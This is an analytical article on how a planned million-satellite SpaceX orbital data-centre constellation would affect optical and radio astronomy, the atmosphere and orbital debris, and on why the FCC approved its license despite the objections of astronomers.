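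It is also unknown at which frequencies the satellites would leak radio signals. AI processors run their memory and data connections at about 1 to 16 GHz, according to Indermuehle and colleagues. Starlink's emission lines near 150 MHz appear to be high multiples of a slow clock's frequency, which carry little of the clock's power. A clock running at 1 to 16 GHz would leak its strongest signals into the range that many large dishes observe.

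Below 350 MHz, the satellites' power systems could interfere with radio telescopes. Much of the low-frequency noise from today's satellites comes from circuits that convert electricity from one voltage to another, and each Starmind satellite will need to convert far more electricity. The simulation covers only 1 to 14 GHz, so it gives no estimate for LOFAR or SKA-Low, which observe at the frequencies this noise affects most.

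### SpaceX's record with radio observatories

SpaceX has a good case where it can prevent interference by steering its transmissions away from telescopes. In 2023, it told the FCC that it had signed a coordination agreement with the National Science Foundation. ExecutiveBiz's *NSF, SpaceX Ink Coordination Agreement to Address Potential Interference From Starlink Satellites* reports that the agreement covers observatories using the 10.6 to 10.7 GHz band. SpaceX says it now shares real-time data with the Very Large Array and the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia so that Starlink satellites can avoid transmitting into a telescope's line of sight.

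In independent trials at two Australian observatories, steering removed every bright satellite pass near the telescope's line of sight, and the receiver overloads stopped. Starmind could use the same technique for its backup links.

SpaceX also told the FCC that Starlink has had "zero reported harmful incidents". That covers only reported incidents, so it doesn't show that radio astronomers have had no interference. The Mopra survey found Starlink leakage in a protected band. European regulators concluded in 2021 that first-generation Starlink satellites would exceed the limits for radio astronomy just below 10.7 GHz unless SpaceX left its lowest channel unused.

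More importantly, steering doesn't reduce leakage. The AAS had raised leakage in its petition, but SpaceX discussed only transmissions and their harmonics in its reply on radio astronomy. The AAS pointed out the omission a week later.

SpaceX could do much to reduce radio leakage from its satellites before launch. Satellite builders already shield their electronics to protect the receivers on the satellite and the rocket, and SpaceX limits leakage in the GPS band from other companies' satellites that share its launches. The *Quiet Skies Report* recommends testing for leakage at more frequencies and lower levels.

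Indermuehle and colleagues calculated that, to protect single dishes from a fleet of 300,000 satellites, each satellite's field strength 10 meters away would have to stay below 18 to 46 decibels relative to one microvolt per meter, depending on the frequency. The leakage lines they calibrated exceed those limits by factors of about 100 to 6,600 in power. But a satellite operator told them that shielding can reduce the field strength to 15 decibels. That would meet nearly all the limits for a million satellites, which are about 5 decibels lower, at 13 to 41.

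## How many satellites can ground-based astronomy bear?

Hainaut puts the limit at about 100,000 satellites, as long as all of them are too faint to see with the naked eye. That figure applies to the worst hours of the night, and his results would allow several times as many at better hours. The limit covers all satellites in orbit, whoever owns them, so a full Starmind alone would be ten times the limit.

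### From 26,000 satellites to 1.7 million

ESO (2020) announced a study by Hainaut and Andrew Williams of 18 planned constellations totaling 26,000 satellites. About 2,300 working satellites were in orbit at the time. Hainaut and Williams concluded that the constellations would "moderately" affect the VLT and the Extremely Large Telescope. Satellites would ruin up to 3% of 1,000-second exposures taken in twilight, and fewer than 0.5% of shorter ones. Astronomers could reduce the damage by closing the shutter as a satellite passed, or by observing where the Earth's shadow hides the satellites.

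The outlook was worse for the Rubin Observatory. Between 30 and 50% of its exposures could be "severely affected", depending on the season, the time of night and the study's simplifying assumptions. ESO said the remedies for its own telescopes would not work at Rubin.

In 2022, Hainaut and two colleagues considered about 60,000 satellites of magnitude 7. They found mitigation was still possible, but only with work at every stage, from designing the satellites and their orbits to scheduling observations and processing images. By 2026, the plans had grown to more than 1.7 million satellites, which Hainaut called "beyond the limit".

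The number of planned satellites had grown more than 60-fold in six years, which is enough to explain the change of tone. But the percentages from 2020 and 2026 can't be compared directly, because the earlier ones are shares of exposures ruined and the later ones are shares of each image's area.

### Filings and funded plans

The total of 1.7 million comes from the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, whose list of large constellations added up to 1,766,623 satellites in February 2026. An October 2024 version of the list, *Enormous ('Mega') Satellite Constellations* on Jonathan's Space Pages, totaled 555,127. SpaceX's application and two Chinese filings account for nearly all of the increase of about 1.2 million.

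Such totals mix satellites that an operator has launched, licensed, filed for or merely announced. *A Registry of Announced, Filed and Deployed Satellite Constellations*, a working draft by Fraire and York (2026), separates these categories. They point out that a filing claims radio spectrum but doesn't oblige anyone to build the satellites. The table sorts the largest proposals into these categories.

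| Proposal | Satellites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | FCC license, with a final debris plan still due for most of the satellites |
| Cinnamon (E-Space) | 337,320 | ITU filing made through Rwanda in 2021 |
| CTC-1 and CTC-2 (China) | About 200,000 together | ITU filings |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | FCC application pending |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | FCC application pending |
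| Reflect Orbital's mirrors | 50,000 | Company's goal for 2035, with an FCC license for one test satellite |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | FCC application pending |

Cinnamon is the easiest to discount. McDowell notes that Greg Wyler, who runs E-Space, and others have indicated that the company doesn't intend to build anything like the number of satellites it registered. That number is also uncertain. The forum post *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* quotes the filing's total, but the filing describes 26 shells of 12,960 satellites each and a single ring around the equator. McDowell lists 360 satellites for the ring, which would bring the total to 337,320, so the official figure looks like a slip.

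The two CTC filings are also separate from what China is building. China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article* tracks six Chinese constellations, with 50,730 planned satellites in total, and includes neither CTC filing. SatNews (2026) called the two filings "just the tip of an iceberg" of filings with the ITU, and noted that McDowell had added up the applications only "with some reservations".

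The American data-center companies have done more than file applications, though in some cases not much more. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, an analysis for the Secure World Foundation, Shi and Christensen (2026) report that Starcloud has launched one demonstration satellite and raised $170 million in its latest funding round. That is about $1,900 for each of the 88,000 satellites it wants. Jeff Bezos backs Blue Origin, but Shi and Christensen say the company has never operated satellites of its own. It also plans a separate network of 5,408 satellites, TeraWave, to carry the data, according to Cosmic Log's *Blue Origin jumps into the data center space race* (2026).

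Without Cinnamon and the CTC filings, McDowell's total falls to about 1.2 million satellites. More than four-fifths of those are Starmind satellites, so whether astronomy faces a million satellites depends mostly on SpaceX.

The smaller data-center plans would still matter because their satellites would use similar orbits. Starcloud and Cowboy Space want terminator orbits between 600 and 1,000 km, and Blue Origin wants sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km. Together they could add nearly 160,000 satellites to the roughly half a million that Starmind would have in terminator orbits. Most would appear in the hours around dusk and dawn, when the losses are already worst.

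The American Astronomical Society (2026) overstated this effect in its comments to the FCC on Starcloud, saying that the sunlit satellites would be visible from many observatories "throughout the entire night". The satellites would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time, but at altitudes of 600 to 850 km they would, on average, sink below the horizon once the Sun was 24 to 28 degrees below it. Only observatories far from the equator could have them in view all night.

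### Where the cap of 100,000 comes from

To find a limit, Hainaut took the mix of internet constellations from the 2022 study and scaled it from 100 to a million satellites, and from magnitude 7 to the brightness of Venus. He then looked for the point at which a telescope would lose as much observing time to satellites as it does to technical faults, which is just under 3% at the VLT. ESO could reduce those faults with more maintenance, but considers 3% a good compromise between the cost of maintenance and the time lost. He put the limit at about 100,000 satellites of magnitude 7.

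Simple arithmetic gives a check. The loss is proportional to the number of satellites, so if a million cost 28%, the number that would cost 3% is

1,000,000 × 3 / 28 ≈ 107,000

The table repeats this for other cases in Hainaut's model. The right-hand column is this arithmetic, not a result he published.

| Case in the model, for FORS2 | Loss | Number that would cost 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One million satellites, worst time and direction | 28% | 107,000 |
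| One million, early night, 30 degrees up toward the Sun | 16% | 190,000 |
| One million, early night, overhead | 5.9% | 510,000 |
| 64,526 internet satellites, early night, 30 degrees up toward the Sun | 0.6% | 320,000 |
| 64,526 internet satellites, early night, overhead | 0.14% | 1.4 million |

The cap therefore matches the worst case for Starmind almost exactly, and every other case would allow more satellites. It is three times stricter than the scaled-up internet constellations seem to require, even in the less favorable direction. A less cautious astronomer could fairly argue for a cap of 200,000 or 300,000, since the 28% loss lasts only a short time each night.

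But the trails may be wider than the model assumes. If each one spoiled a strip 20 arcseconds wide, as Jangid and colleagues assumed for Rubin, instead of 5, every number in the right-hand column would fall to a quarter of its value. The limit would then be only 27,000 satellites in the worst case and about 130,000 in the overhead case for Starmind. Since the estimates could be too high or too low, 100,000 is a reasonable round number.

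Hainaut told ESO that 100,000 satellites is "not a hard number" and that he would prefer 50,000. Each additional satellite does about as much harm as the one before, so the harm doesn't jump at 100,000. The 3% threshold is also a judgment. An astronomer willing to lose as much to satellites as to bad weather, about 10%, could accept about 360,000 of them, even in the worst case.

### Why brighter satellites lower the cap

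The limit depends on brightness as well as number, because a few bright satellites can do as much damage to some cameras as many faint ones. Hainaut calculated that the Rubin Observatory would lose 3% of its data to 2,000 satellites of magnitude 6, and 30% to 20,000. At magnitude 5, only a few hundred would be tolerable. The limit falls so steeply because satellites brighter than magnitude 7 start to leave ghosts across Rubin's detectors.

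These figures are probably too strict for Starmind. They come from the scaled-up internet constellations, some of which fly as low as 328 km. A satellite that low puts more light on each pixel than a higher one with the same magnitude when both are scaled to 550 km. Scaled in proportion, Hainaut's separate calculation for Starmind implies that 20,000 satellites of magnitude 6 would cause a loss of only 0.8 to 3.2% for Rubin, about a tenth or less of his general figure. The loss in the licensed orbits would be somewhat higher, since that calculation appears to include satellites up to 2,000 km.

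Both calculations also seem to count an image as entirely lost if it contains a bright enough trail. If ghosts instead spoil ten times the area of the trail, it would take between 94,000 and 250,000 satellites of magnitude 5, rather than a few hundred, to cause a 3% loss at Rubin.

Hainaut is right that brighter satellites call for a lower cap, but it is unclear how much lower. Rubin's astronomers can answer this better with observations than with a model, because thousands of Starlink satellites brighter than magnitude 7 already cross the sky above the telescope.

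### Reflect Orbital's mirrors

Reflect Orbital's satellites would harm astronomy because they are meant to be bright, whereas Starmind's should be as dark as SpaceX can make them. Reflect Orbital wants to sell reflected sunlight at night to solar farms, rescue teams and construction sites. It plans 5,000 mirrors by 2030 and 50,000 by 2035, each perhaps 55 meters across.

Hainaut assumed that no mirror would point its beam at or near an observatory. Even so, each would look about as bright as Venus from outside the beam, and with 50,000 in orbit, about 1,300 would be in the sky at once. FORS2 would lose only 0.2 to 0.7% of each image to the trails themselves early in the night. But for Rubin, each mirror would be more than 25,000 times as bright as the magnitude 7 limit allows, and a single trail could ruin the whole image.

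ESO exaggerates slightly when it says that every Rubin image would be lost while the mirrors are sunlit. Hainaut's model gives an average of 0.3 trails per 15-second image overhead and 1.2 at 30 degrees toward the Sun. If the trails fall at random, about 26% of overhead images and 70% of those at 30 degrees would contain at least one. For 30-second exposures, the figures are about 46% and 91%.

The mirrors would also light up the air. Hainaut found that 5,000 of them would add 20 to 30% to the natural brightness of a dark sky, and 50,000 would make it three to four times as bright, like the sky on the edge of a suburb. A one-hour observation of a faint object would then take three or four hours. A million Starmind satellites at magnitude 7 would add only 0.1 to 0.2% in the same way. The mirrors' effect would fade as the Earth's shadow covered them, but the sky would not return to observatory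 standard until the Sun was 48 degrees below the horizon, which never happens on a summer night at the VLT.

The figure of three to four times depends heavily on how much of its light each mirror sends into the beam. Hainaut assumed a tenth, with the rest scattered in all directions. He acknowledged that the split is hard to estimate, and expected wrinkles and aging to degrade the surface. His assumption makes the beam about four times as bright as the full Moon, which is consistent with the company's website.

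However, Scientific American's *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* gives the same brightness for Eärendil-1, the test satellite that the FCC approved in July. Its mirror is 18 meters wide, with about a tenth of the area of the full-size mirrors. A mirror that small could produce such a bright beam only if nearly all the light it reflected went into the beam. If the full-size mirrors did the same and scattered a tenth of their light, they would brighten the sky a ninth as much as Hainaut calculated. The full fleet would then make the sky 30 to 40% brighter.

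That would still be at least 30 times the 1% that the best observatory sites try to stay below. The figure also leaves out light that the air scatters from the beams, which could matter to an observatory near a customer. The test should at least show how much light a real mirror scatters. Reflect Orbital told Scientific American that it would share the test data and was working on a coordination agreement with the National Science Foundation.

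### Launches, reentries and collisions

Hainaut's cap is meant to protect only telescopes. Astronomers have also warned about crowded orbits and effects on the atmosphere, but Hainaut treats both as outside his study. "My job is astronomy", he told ESO, adding that he hoped experts in other fields would assess the rest.

The best-supported of these warnings is that burning satellites leave metal in the upper atmosphere. In its comments on Starcloud, the AAS cited a 2023 paper in which Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported finding metals from reentering spacecraft in particles from the stratosphere. The metal's effects there are less certain. The AAS said that fine particles of aluminum oxide could seed clouds, alter the Earth's heat balance and make the upper air less transparent to telescopes, but it did not quantify these effects. Shi and Christensen describe the effects of mass reentry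 as "not yet fully understood".

The amount of satellite material that would reenter the atmosphere is a reason for concern. The AAS calculated that Starcloud would have to bring down 17,600 satellites a year if each lasted five years. On the same basis, a full Starmind would bring down 200,000. If Starship carries about 100 tonnes and 30 to 50 satellites per flight, each satellite weighs two to three tonnes, and 400,000 tonnes or more would reenter every year. Natural meteoric dust adds about 15,000 tonnes a year. Not all of the satellite material would vaporize, and SpaceX wants to send some old satellites to higher orbits instead, but nobody has observed the effects of a load anywhere near that size.

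Replacing those satellites would take at least 4,000 launches a year, or 11 a day. There were a little over 300 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. ESO says that so many launches would harm air quality, which is plausible, but neither ESO nor the AAS has estimated the harm. Of the environmental claims astronomers have made, this is the one they have supported least.

The risk of satellite collisions is well established, but its size is uncertain. The AAS objected to Starcloud's argument that satellites fill only a tiny fraction of the space in their orbits. It compared the argument to telling racing drivers not to worry about crashes because their cars cover so little of the track. Satellites travel at about 7 km per second along paths that cross, so close approaches are frequent even when most of the space is empty.

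Shi and Christensen explain why rules written for single satellites may fail for very large fleets. They consider three typical standards: a 99% success rate for disposal, a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision and a 1-in-10,000 risk that surviving debris will injure or kill someone. SpaceX would go through a million satellites every five years. If that many satellites only just met each standard, 10,000 would be stranded in orbit, about 1,000 would collide with something, and falling debris would cause about 100 casualties.

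These are limits, not forecasts. Shi and Christensen say that SpaceX generally operates Starlink to state-of-the-art safety standards, and that nobody should assume its practices will scale up automatically or that the worst will happen. Mistakes at higher altitudes have longer-lasting effects, though. Air drag clears fragments from 500 km within years, but at 1,000 km they can stay in orbit for centuries. Nearly all of Starmind would fly in the four upper shells.

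Collisions would affect telescopes too, because debris reflects sunlight. Breaking an object up exposes more surface, so a cube cut into 1,000 cubes, each a tenth as wide, has ten times the total surface area. Operators can't darken the fragments or turn them edge-on. The fragments are too faint to leave trails, so their light adds to the sky background.

In 2021, Miroslav Kocifaj and colleagues estimated the glow from the debris that would accompany a large satellite population. According to Hainaut's summary, this glow could add about 9% to the brightness of a dark sky, and up to 12% at the end of twilight. Both figures are far higher than the contribution from light scattered by intact Starmind satellites at magnitude 7. The first is close to the IAU's general limit of 10% for light pollution, and the second is above it.

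The estimate is rough, and Hainaut says it needs refining. Kocifaj's team assumed that debris would grow in proportion to the number of satellites. The actual amount could be much lower if an operator is careful, or much higher after one bad collision in a crowded orbital shell.

### How many satellites will fly?

However, most of the proposed satellites may never be built. Shi and Christensen note that SpaceX's filings for its stock market listing describe orbital data centers as an early-stage idea with "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies". In its prospectus, SpaceX planned only a test by 2028, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), although the company now hopes to fly prototypes sooner.

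Outside analysts also expect far fewer satellites. ABI Research's *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts up to 18,600 active data-center satellites by 2035 across all companies, while SpaceX's license alone covers 100,000. S&P Global notes that companies deploy far fewer satellites than they request from the FCC, and that Kepler Communications' orbital data center has just 44 graphics processors.

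Launch capacity leads to a similar conclusion. The Starship flights that regulators have so far approved or cleared could carry about 7,250 Starmind satellites a year. If each satellite lasts five years, that rate could sustain a fleet of at most about 36,000, because after five years new satellites would only replace old ones.

This is a strong argument against treating 1.7 million as a forecast, and Hainaut's predictions of "devastating" losses assume more satellites than will probably be in orbit in the next decade. It is a weaker argument against the cap, since SpaceX's 42,000 planned Starlink satellites and the six Chinese constellations alone would total almost 93,000. Adding ABI Research's 18,600 data centers would bring the total to about 111,000, and adding 36,000 Starmind satellites instead would bring it to about 129,000.

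Those internet constellations may also fall short of their planned numbers, as Starlink has so far. If companies built half of the 111,000 satellites, there would be about 56,000, close to the number that Hainaut and his colleagues judged manageable in 2022.

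## Why did the FCC approve Starmind despite the objections?

The FCC approved Starmind because it found that the system would serve the public interest, and because it treated harm to astronomy and the environment as outside its authority. It therefore did not have to decide whether the astronomers' predictions were right. The FCC is probably right that it cannot set brightness limits for satellites, but its position that astronomy is outside its authority is weaker, because it considered astronomy in earlier licenses for SpaceX.

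### What the objectors asked for

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC opened the application for comment on 4 February. FCC chairman Brendan Carr "welcomed" the proposal, according to Advanced Television's *FCC welcomes Musk’s 1m satellite plan* (2026). The FCC gave the public until 6 March to object, SpaceX until 16 March to answer, and everyone until 23 March to reply.

On 11 March, while the case was still open, Carr, the head of the FCC, publicly rebuked Amazon, one of the petitioners. He wrote on X that it should worry about its own late satellites rather than file petitions against companies that were launching thousands. SpaceX quoted the post in its answer five days later. Carr did not criticize the astronomers in the post, and the FCC's Space Bureau issued the eventual order.

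So many members of the public commented that SpaceX said it could not answer them individually. ESO, the Royal Astronomical Society and the IAU worked together on their response, though SpaceX cited a separate filing from each in its answer. The AAS went further and filed a petition to deny, a formal request that the FCC refuse the license. Amazon and Viasat also filed petitions to deny, mainly over radio interference and crowded orbits.

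In its March reply, the American Astronomical Society (AAS) said that SpaceX had misread its petition as a request for an environmental review. Before the satellites were deployed, the AAS wanted the FCC to make SpaceX carry out or pay for a study of how they would affect US-funded observatories and what that would cost taxpayers. It called this "fundamentally different from an environmental review" and urged the FCC to deny the license because SpaceX had not shown that the US investment in these observatories would be safe.

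This was a shrewd way to frame the request, because the Rubin Observatory was built with American money but is in Chile, so a law about the American environment might not cover damage to it. But this approach meant the AAS had to rely on the FCC's general duty to serve the public interest, which leaves the agency a great deal of discretion.

The Secure World Foundation, a space-sustainability nonprofit, took a milder position. It asked for a "robust technical review" of the orbital data center applications, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The review would have covered launches, reentries, radio interference and "cumulative impacts on dark and quiet skies." Cumulative impacts matter because the FCC considers one company's application at a time, while a telescope's losses depend on all operators' satellites combined.

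NASA also raised concerns about collisions, the disposal of old satellites, and launches that would have to pass through the constellation. It warned that the satellites' lasers could disturb sensitive instruments in space. SpaceX promised to coordinate with NASA on all of these issues. It praised NASA's "productive suggestions" while dismissing those of Amazon and Viasat as "fearmongering".

### How SpaceX answered

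SpaceX was much more polite to the astronomers than to its competitors. It described their comments as thoughtful, repeated its goal of magnitude 7 and said it had already begun to coordinate with NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Rubin Observatory. But it presented these efforts as voluntary. It said the FCC had no rules on satellite brightness, "nor would it have jurisdiction" to make any.

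SpaceX made that statement in half a sentence of a 25-page filing and cited no law or court decision to support it, while giving about four pages to environmental review. The FCC nevertheless reached the same conclusion in November, which gave it a stronger basis for denying the AAS's petition than any argument about telescopes could have.

The Communications Act, the 1934 law that created the FCC, requires a hearing if an application raises a "substantial and material question of fact", though the FCC rarely holds one for a satellite. The AAS echoed this wording in its reply, saying that the record contained "substantial and material questions" about the harm to federal observatories. But a fact is material only if it could change the decision. Once the FCC had ruled that astronomy was outside its authority, no evidence about telescopes could be material.

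SpaceX also offered to deploy the satellites in phases, starting with far fewer than the maximum, measuring the effects on the atmosphere and making any necessary adjustments before scaling up. The AAS took this as "an implicit acknowledgement" that the threats were real. That reads too much into the offer, since a company can sensibly test a new system without conceding that it is dangerous.

The offer would have been more useful as a license condition. The FCC could have let SpaceX launch a first batch and required brightness measurements before approving the rest. SpaceX does need further approval for the four upper shells, but that depends on its debris plan, not on how the first satellites affect telescopes or the atmosphere.

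### Why there was no environmental review

Several other objectors did want an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). To comply with NEPA, a federal agency can write a full environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment of whether one is needed. It can also apply a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of decisions that the agency has already found to be normally harmless.

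The FCC adopted such an exclusion in 1986, and it covers nearly everything the agency licenses, including satellites. The FCC reasoned that its licensing decisions have no significant effect on the environment, individually or cumulatively. That was a safe assumption when only a few hundred satellites were working in orbit, but it is much harder to defend for a single license covering a million. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FCC reexamine whether the exclusion should apply to large constellations.

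An objector can overcome the exclusion by showing that a particular project may have a significant effect. SpaceX argued that the objector must also show "extraordinary circumstances". Both tests are hard to meet when the applicant has not finished designing the satellite. The AAS pointed out that neither the application nor SpaceX's answer gave the satellites' size, which is needed to estimate how bright they would look or how much metal they would leave in the atmosphere.

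SpaceX mainly argued that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) doesn't apply in space. In 2023, Congress exempted decisions with "effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". SpaceX said that satellite operations, including reentry, are "inarguably extraterritorial".

The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), a group that opposes exempting space from environmental protection, disputed this in its reply, arguing that the FCC cannot separate the satellites from the rockets that carry them, which launch from the United States and leave soot in the air above it. It also cited 17 state attorneys general who told the FCC in September 2025 that it could not lawfully exclude satellites from environmental review.

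The center has the better reading of the word "entirely". Satellites leave trails in images from telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii as well as Chile, and metal from burning satellites spreads through an atmosphere that the United States shares with other countries. It is hard to see how these effects could be entirely outside US jurisdiction. SpaceX also relied on effects on Earth when it told the FCC that orbital data centers would save land and water and reduce pollution. If those benefits count in favor of the license, environmental harm on Earth should count too.

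The center's argument about rockets is less convincing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already reviews the environmental effects of launches, and in 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the FCC to rely on those reviews. Regulators have so far approved or cleared only a small fraction of the Starship flights a full Starmind would need, but SpaceX would have to go back to the FAA for the rest. The real gap is that no agency has reviewed the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

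The law had also shifted in SpaceX's favor. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much a NEPA review should cover. It added that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it doesn't regulate. The Trump administration withdrew the White House regulations that had guided NEPA reviews for decades. SpaceX and the center both cited those regulations in March, a year after the withdrawal. SpaceX cited them for the "extraordinary circumstances" test, and the center cited them to argue that launches and satellites belong in one review.

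On 30 September, eight weeks before it approved Starmind, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA entirely. *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) described the vote as part of a wider effort to deregulate, and *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (SatNews, 2026) reported that the agency opened up 1,000 MHz of spectrum at the same time. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the change. Its *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* (Neal, 2026) said that the FCC's role in licensing satellites is "appropriately limited to communications-related functions", and noted that the rules on orbital debris would stay in place.

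The vote made an environmental review of Starmind unlikely, whatever the objectors filed. It also makes the 1986 exclusion less important, because the FCC doesn't need an exclusion for decisions that NEPA doesn't cover.

The FCC could cite a statute, a long-standing exclusion and a favorable court decision, and a categorical exclusion is one way of complying with NEPA. Earthjustice's charge that the FCC "ignored the law so blatantly", reported by Alaska Native News, is therefore too strong. The critics have a better case that the FCC stretched the statute, the exclusion and the court decision to cover a project far larger than they were meant to cover.

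### What the earlier court decisions settled

SpaceX told the FCC that the agency and the courts had "consistently rejected these exact arguments". Earlier objections did fail, but those cases were narrower than SpaceX suggested.

In *Viasat v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit found Viasat's fear of a collision too speculative to give the company a right to sue, so it did not decide whether NEPA required a review of the Starlink satellites in question. In *International Dark-Sky Association v. FCC* (2024), the same court did decide the NEPA question, and upheld the FCC's decision to license 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites without a review. Starmind would have a million satellites, about 133 times as many, so a finding that 7,500 would cause no significant harm is very weak evidence of what a million would do.

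The 2024 court decision is also hard to reconcile with the FCC's new position. According to SpaceX, the court endorsed the FCC's finding that the company's work to darken its satellites was enough to prevent significant effects. To make that finding, the FCC had to consider how reflected sunlight affects astronomy. SpaceX was therefore relying on a case in which the FCC had considered a harm that SpaceX now said was outside the agency's authority.

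The evidence on reentry had changed too. The FCC had earlier relied on two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of burning satellites negligible next to other human activities. In January 2026 it said that objectors "have not presented any new information on the record". For Starmind, the AAS did present new information, citing research from 2023 to 2025 that included a paper by Christopher Maloney and colleagues. By the center's account, that paper found that reentering satellites could leave about as much aluminum oxide as meteoroids do by 2040, and change stratospheric temperatures by 1.5°C. These results don't prove that Starmind would do serious damage, but they are a good reason not to reuse the earlier finding.

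An older case, *United Keetoowah Band v. FCC* (2019), helps the objectors more. The D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC order that exempted small cellphone transmitters from environmental review. Each transmitter was minor, but the FCC expected companies to install enormous numbers of them, and the court held that the agency had not justified treating the harm as negligible. The parallel with a million satellites is close, although Congress and the Supreme Court have narrowed NEPA since then.

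### From coordination to no jurisdiction

The FCC has become steadily less willing to deal with optical astronomy, as its decisions on SpaceX and Reflect Orbital show.

| Date | What the FCC approved | How it treated optical astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites | Required SpaceX to seek an agreement with the NSF |
| January 2026 | 7,500 more of them | Relied on SpaceX's coordination with NASA and the NSF |
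| July 2026 | One Reflect Orbital test mirror | Declined to weigh it |
| November 2026 | Up to 1,000,000 Starmind satellites | Treated it as outside its jurisdiction |

The 2022 condition led to a coordination agreement between SpaceX and the NSF, announced the following month, in which SpaceX committed to work toward dimming its satellites to magnitude 7. Most Starlink satellites are still brighter than that, but the condition gave the NSF a recognized role and SpaceX a reason to keep talking to astronomers.

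In January 2026, the FCC was also more cautious about how many satellites it would authorize. SpaceX had asked for nearly 30,000 second-generation satellites, and the FCC deferred its decision on any beyond the first 15,000. Ten months later, it authorized a million satellites of a kind no one had flown before.

The clearest warning that the FCC would set aside astronomers' objections came in July, when it declined to consider astronomy in licensing Reflect Orbital's mirror, which was built to light up the ground. After that, it was never likely to consider sunlight reflected accidentally by solar panels. The Reflect Orbital license covered only one test satellite, so leaving astronomy out of the decision risked little immediate harm. The FCC then applied the same reasoning to Starmind, the largest constellation anyone has ever licensed.

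The FCC (2026) also replaced many of its satellite licensing rules that July, to eliminate what it called "a large swath of unnecessary licensing and operating rules". All three commissioners voted for the change, including the Democrat, Anna Gomez, so the FCC's push to license satellites faster has some support from both parties.

The Starmind order appears to drop the duty to coordinate with astronomers, since the conditions CircleID lists don't require SpaceX to coordinate with the NSF, NASA or any observatory. SpaceX has promised to work with all of them anyway, and it has kept similar promises before. But the FCC can't enforce a voluntary promise as it can a license condition, so SpaceX could abandon the work if it became expensive.

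### Does a gap in the law give the FCC more power?

The AAS argues that the FCC should act because the law doesn't assign any agency to limit how bright satellites may be, and the AAS is right about this gap. The FAA licenses launches and reentries, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, and the NSF pays for telescopes but licenses nothing.

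However, a federal agency has only the authority that Congress gives it, a principle the Supreme Court applied to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). A gap in the law therefore does not by itself expand the FCC's powers. If Congress has not authorized any agency to regulate satellite brightness, none may do so until Congress acts.

Congress has also assigned this kind of responsibility when it wanted to. It expressly allowed the FCC to require paint and lights on radio towers that might endanger aircraft. In 2000 it banned advertisements in orbit that people could recognize from the ground without a telescope, and assigned enforcement to the Department of Transportation. Both laws suggest that the FCC has no general power over how things in the sky look.

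The AAS has a stronger argument in the Communications Act, which lets the FCC grant a license only if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Wasting billions of dollars' worth of public telescopes is against the public interest in the ordinary sense. But the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) that such words take their meaning from the purpose of the law they appear in, and the Communications Act is about communication by wire and radio. If the FCC could refuse a license for any harm to the public, its power would extend far beyond communications.

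However, the FCC doesn't limit itself to radio either. Its debris rules govern how satellites must avoid collisions and where they must go at the end of their missions, and it is using those rules to hold back most of Starmind. No law expressly gives it that power, so it relies on the same public-interest standard that the AAS invoked. The FCC can reply that debris threatens other communications satellites, whereas reflected sunlight does not. That distinction is reasonable, but the FCC chose to make it, and it drew the line differently in 2022.

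The benefits that the FCC claimed for Starmind also have little to do with communication. Telecompaper's *SpaceX wins FCC approval for data centre constellation in space* reports that the approval is meant to help meet rising demand for AI computing, and Carr presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead. The satellites will hardly use radio. If the FCC can count faster AI as a public benefit of a radio license, then to be consistent it should also count damage to telescopes as a harm.

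The FCC has not given a convincing reason why it is not allowed even to consider astronomy, although the AAS has not shown that the FCC must protect it. The FCC probably cannot impose a brightness limit, but it could have taken the milder step of repeating the 2022 condition and requiring SpaceX to seek an agreement with the NSF. SpaceX would have had little ground to object, because it had already told the FCC that it was coordinating with the NSF.

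## Who could still limit the constellation?

The FCC has the most control over the number of Starmind satellites because SpaceX needs its further approval to fill the four upper shells. No authority has clear power to limit the satellites' brightness. Congress could create that power, and a proposed European law might do so for companies that sell services in Europe.

| Who | Power over the number of satellites | Power over their brightness |
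|---|---|---|
| FCC | Strong, through its debris rules and deadlines | None, in its own view |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Strong, through launch approvals | None |
| Federal courts | Can send the license back to the FCC | Can decide whether the FCC may consider it |
| Congress | Can set a limit by law | Can set a limit by law |
| UN space committee | Can recommend limits if no member objects | Can recommend limits if no member objects |
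| International Telecommunication Union | Weak, through rights to radio frequencies | None |
| European Union and other countries | Can set conditions for doing business there | Can set conditions for doing business there |

### Appeals within the FCC

The FCC's Space Bureau issued the license, not the three commissioners who head the agency. Opponents have 30 days to ask the bureau to reconsider the decision or the full Commission to review it. The thirtieth day is Christmas Day, so the deadline moves to Monday 28 December. The AAS, Amazon and Viasat can file easily because they petitioned against the application. A newcomer would have to explain why it did not object earlier.

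Neither request would automatically suspend the license, and neither is likely to succeed, since the FCC's chairman celebrated the approval the day it came out. DarkSky has already filed a similar request against Reflect Orbital's test mirror, according to SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026).

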